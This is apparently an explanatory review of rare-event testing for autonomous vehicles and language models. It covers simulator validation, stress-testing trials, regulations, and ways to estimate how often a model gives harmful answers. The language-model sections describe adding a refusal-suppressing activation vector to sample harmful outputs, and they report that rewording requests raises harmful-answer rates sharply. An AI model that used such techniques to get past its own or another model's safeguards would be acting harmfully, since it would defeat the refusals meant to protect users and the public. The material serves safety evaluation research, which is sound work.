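Engineers can compare a simulator with road data on events that happen often, such as hard braking or minor conflicts. Agreement on these events is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the rate of a rare crash with a different cause. Suppose a simulator gives a crash rate of 10^-8 per mile and the true rate is 10^-7. A fleet would have to drive about 63 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least three crashes, the number needed to reject the simulator's rate at the 5 per cent level. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in four months, but few other developers could do so before releasing a new version.

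### Use in industry

In a truck trial published in July 2026, Warner and colleagues tested a motorway scenario in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. In the same comparison, the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple controller that Arief and colleagues used in their car-following test, crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs. Results on such controllers may therefore be weak evidence about commercial software.

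They gave adaptive stress testing and DiFS, the diffusion-based failure sampler, 1,000 training runs each and then evaluated both on 300 more.

| | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision found | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-density of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |

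Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than DiFS, but they were less varied, tending to repeat one pattern, and the noise behind them was much less likely. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine DiFS collisions as physically unavoidable, given the truck's maximum braking, and five as failures of the planning software. Those five are the most useful result for engineers, who can investigate why the truck did not brake in time.

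The trial did not estimate a failure probability. The only upper bound on μ comes from the 2,000 runs without a failure. By the rule of three, they put μ below 1.5 × 10^-3 at 95 per cent confidence, for this scenario and the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues also do not examine how the simulation differs from reality.

In a May 2026 review, Song and colleagues examined how engineers at one long-established carmaker view methods of this kind. They presented 21 practitioners with 17 research papers on testing end-to-end driving systems, in which a neural network handles the whole path from sensors to control. Sixteen of the papers present methods for generating dangerous scenarios, and only one of those methods is meant to estimate a failure probability. It learns a distribution of car-following situations from real traffic and applies subset simulation.

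The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation. They also doubted whether some generated scenarios were realistic, and said complicated pipelines would be hard to fit into their existing tools. When five of them rated 12 open questions, how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing is complete both scored 4.4 out of 5, followed by the credibility of simulation at 4.2. These engineers were more concerned about the scenarios and the simulator than about the choice of sampling algorithm, although one company cannot represent the industry.

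### What vehicle rules require

Regulators allow simulation but expect manufacturers to justify it. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the tool is valid for the scenario in question and that its results correlate with physical tests. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out principles for assessing virtual tests, covering the simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

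The EU regulation also gives an indicative target of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. The regulation does not specify a sampling method for simulation.

The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the Act sets no numerical standard. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal government does not approve vehicles before sale.

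### Language models with a fixed prompt

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. For a fixed prompt, the tester can therefore read p directly from the model and run the deployed model itself instead of a simulator. The estimate for the deployed system is still uncertain, because nobody knows the distribution of prompts that users will send and because the failure set depends on a judge, often another language model, that decides whether a response is harmful.

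Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show that one response per prompt is not enough to reveal harmful behaviour. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

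To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they use an unsafe version of the model as the proposal. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes refusals less likely, draw responses from the altered model, and weight each response by its likelihood ratio. The cross-entropy method chooses the strength of the vector, how much of the original model to mix in at each token, and when to switch back to the original. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agree with those from 10,000 samples from the original model.

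This mixing protects less than the defensive mixture described earlier. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, a single token's weight cannot exceed 2, but the limit for 20 tokens is about a million. Switching back to the original model early limits this growth, because later tokens contribute a factor of 1. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the problem of undersampled failures, discussed earlier, also arises with language models. Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, too low for 10,000 plain samples to check.

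Their most important result for deployment is that the estimated probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability was 9.3 × 10^-7 in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewrite. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the same question is worded differently.

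Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting instead. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into bins by how likely they seem to lead to failure. They then copy some and drop others so that each occupied bin holds about the same number, and divide each bin's total weight equally among its responses. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that fail, and it is unbiased however the bins are chosen. The method needs no Metropolis–Hastings moves because the copies diverge as the model generates more text.

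The gains so far are small. On a prompt where a small story-writing model produced toxic text with probability about 1.2 × 10^-5, the best settings were only about twice as efficient as plain Monte Carlo. Forming the bins from the toxicity score alone was less efficient than plain Monte Carlo, because the beginning of a story reveals little about its ending. Bins that used the model's internal activations for the early tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues report average estimates within 1 to 4 per cent of the reference value for those settings, but the reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28 per cent.

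Samples from the splitting method are easier to reuse if the definition of failure changes. Lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true probability of failure on another prompt from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Reused samples from two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, because those proposals had concentrated on the original failures. Most versions of the splitting method gave estimates within about 2 per cent of the reference.

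### Unknown prompts and forecasts of rare behaviour

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a model outputs a particular target token on prompts drawn at random from a given distribution. The model always chooses its most likely token, so the randomness comes only from the prompts.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies AMLS to this task. Small random moves are awkward in text, so the sampler moves through the model's activations just before the model selects a token. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest other token. Parulekar and Liu tested models with one, two and four layers on probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-5, and computed reference values from 4.3 billion random prompts per input distribution.

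Importance samplers that searched through prompts often found no failures and estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. An older activation-based method tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method ranked first depended on how heavily the evaluation penalised underestimates.

Parulekar and Liu trace some of splitting's worst underestimates to the tails of the distribution they fitted to the activations. The problem described at the start of this section therefore arises here too, even though the prompt distribution was known exactly. The sampler can also reach activations that no text produces. The test prompts were strings of independent tokens, not realistic requests. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates do not certify safety.

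Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how the worst prompt becomes more dangerous as a model receives more of them. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability of a harmful response, then fit a straight line to the ten highest values after a double logarithm:

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = A + B ln n,

where Q(n) is the probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. If Q is 10^-6 for one prompt in 100 and 10^-4 for one in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The line then predicts about 0.002 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for one in 100,000.

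In misuse tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests used the probability of one specified harmful output, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude, and a service that handles billions of requests would need a longer extrapolation.

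Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues make similar forecasts by randomly splitting one collection of rewritten requests, so both parts come from the same distribution. Real users may write differently from the test prompts, and an attacker can keep changing the wording until an attack succeeds.

Conversations and software agents add another difficulty, because the model's outputs affect its later inputs. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method with a simulated user who replies at each turn, and multiplying the likelihood ratios across turns, but they tested only single responses. The simulated user would serve the same purpose as the traffic model in a driving test. For an agent that browses websites or runs programs, the tester would also have to model how the websites and programs respond. Errors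 in that model or in the simulated user would carry over into μ.
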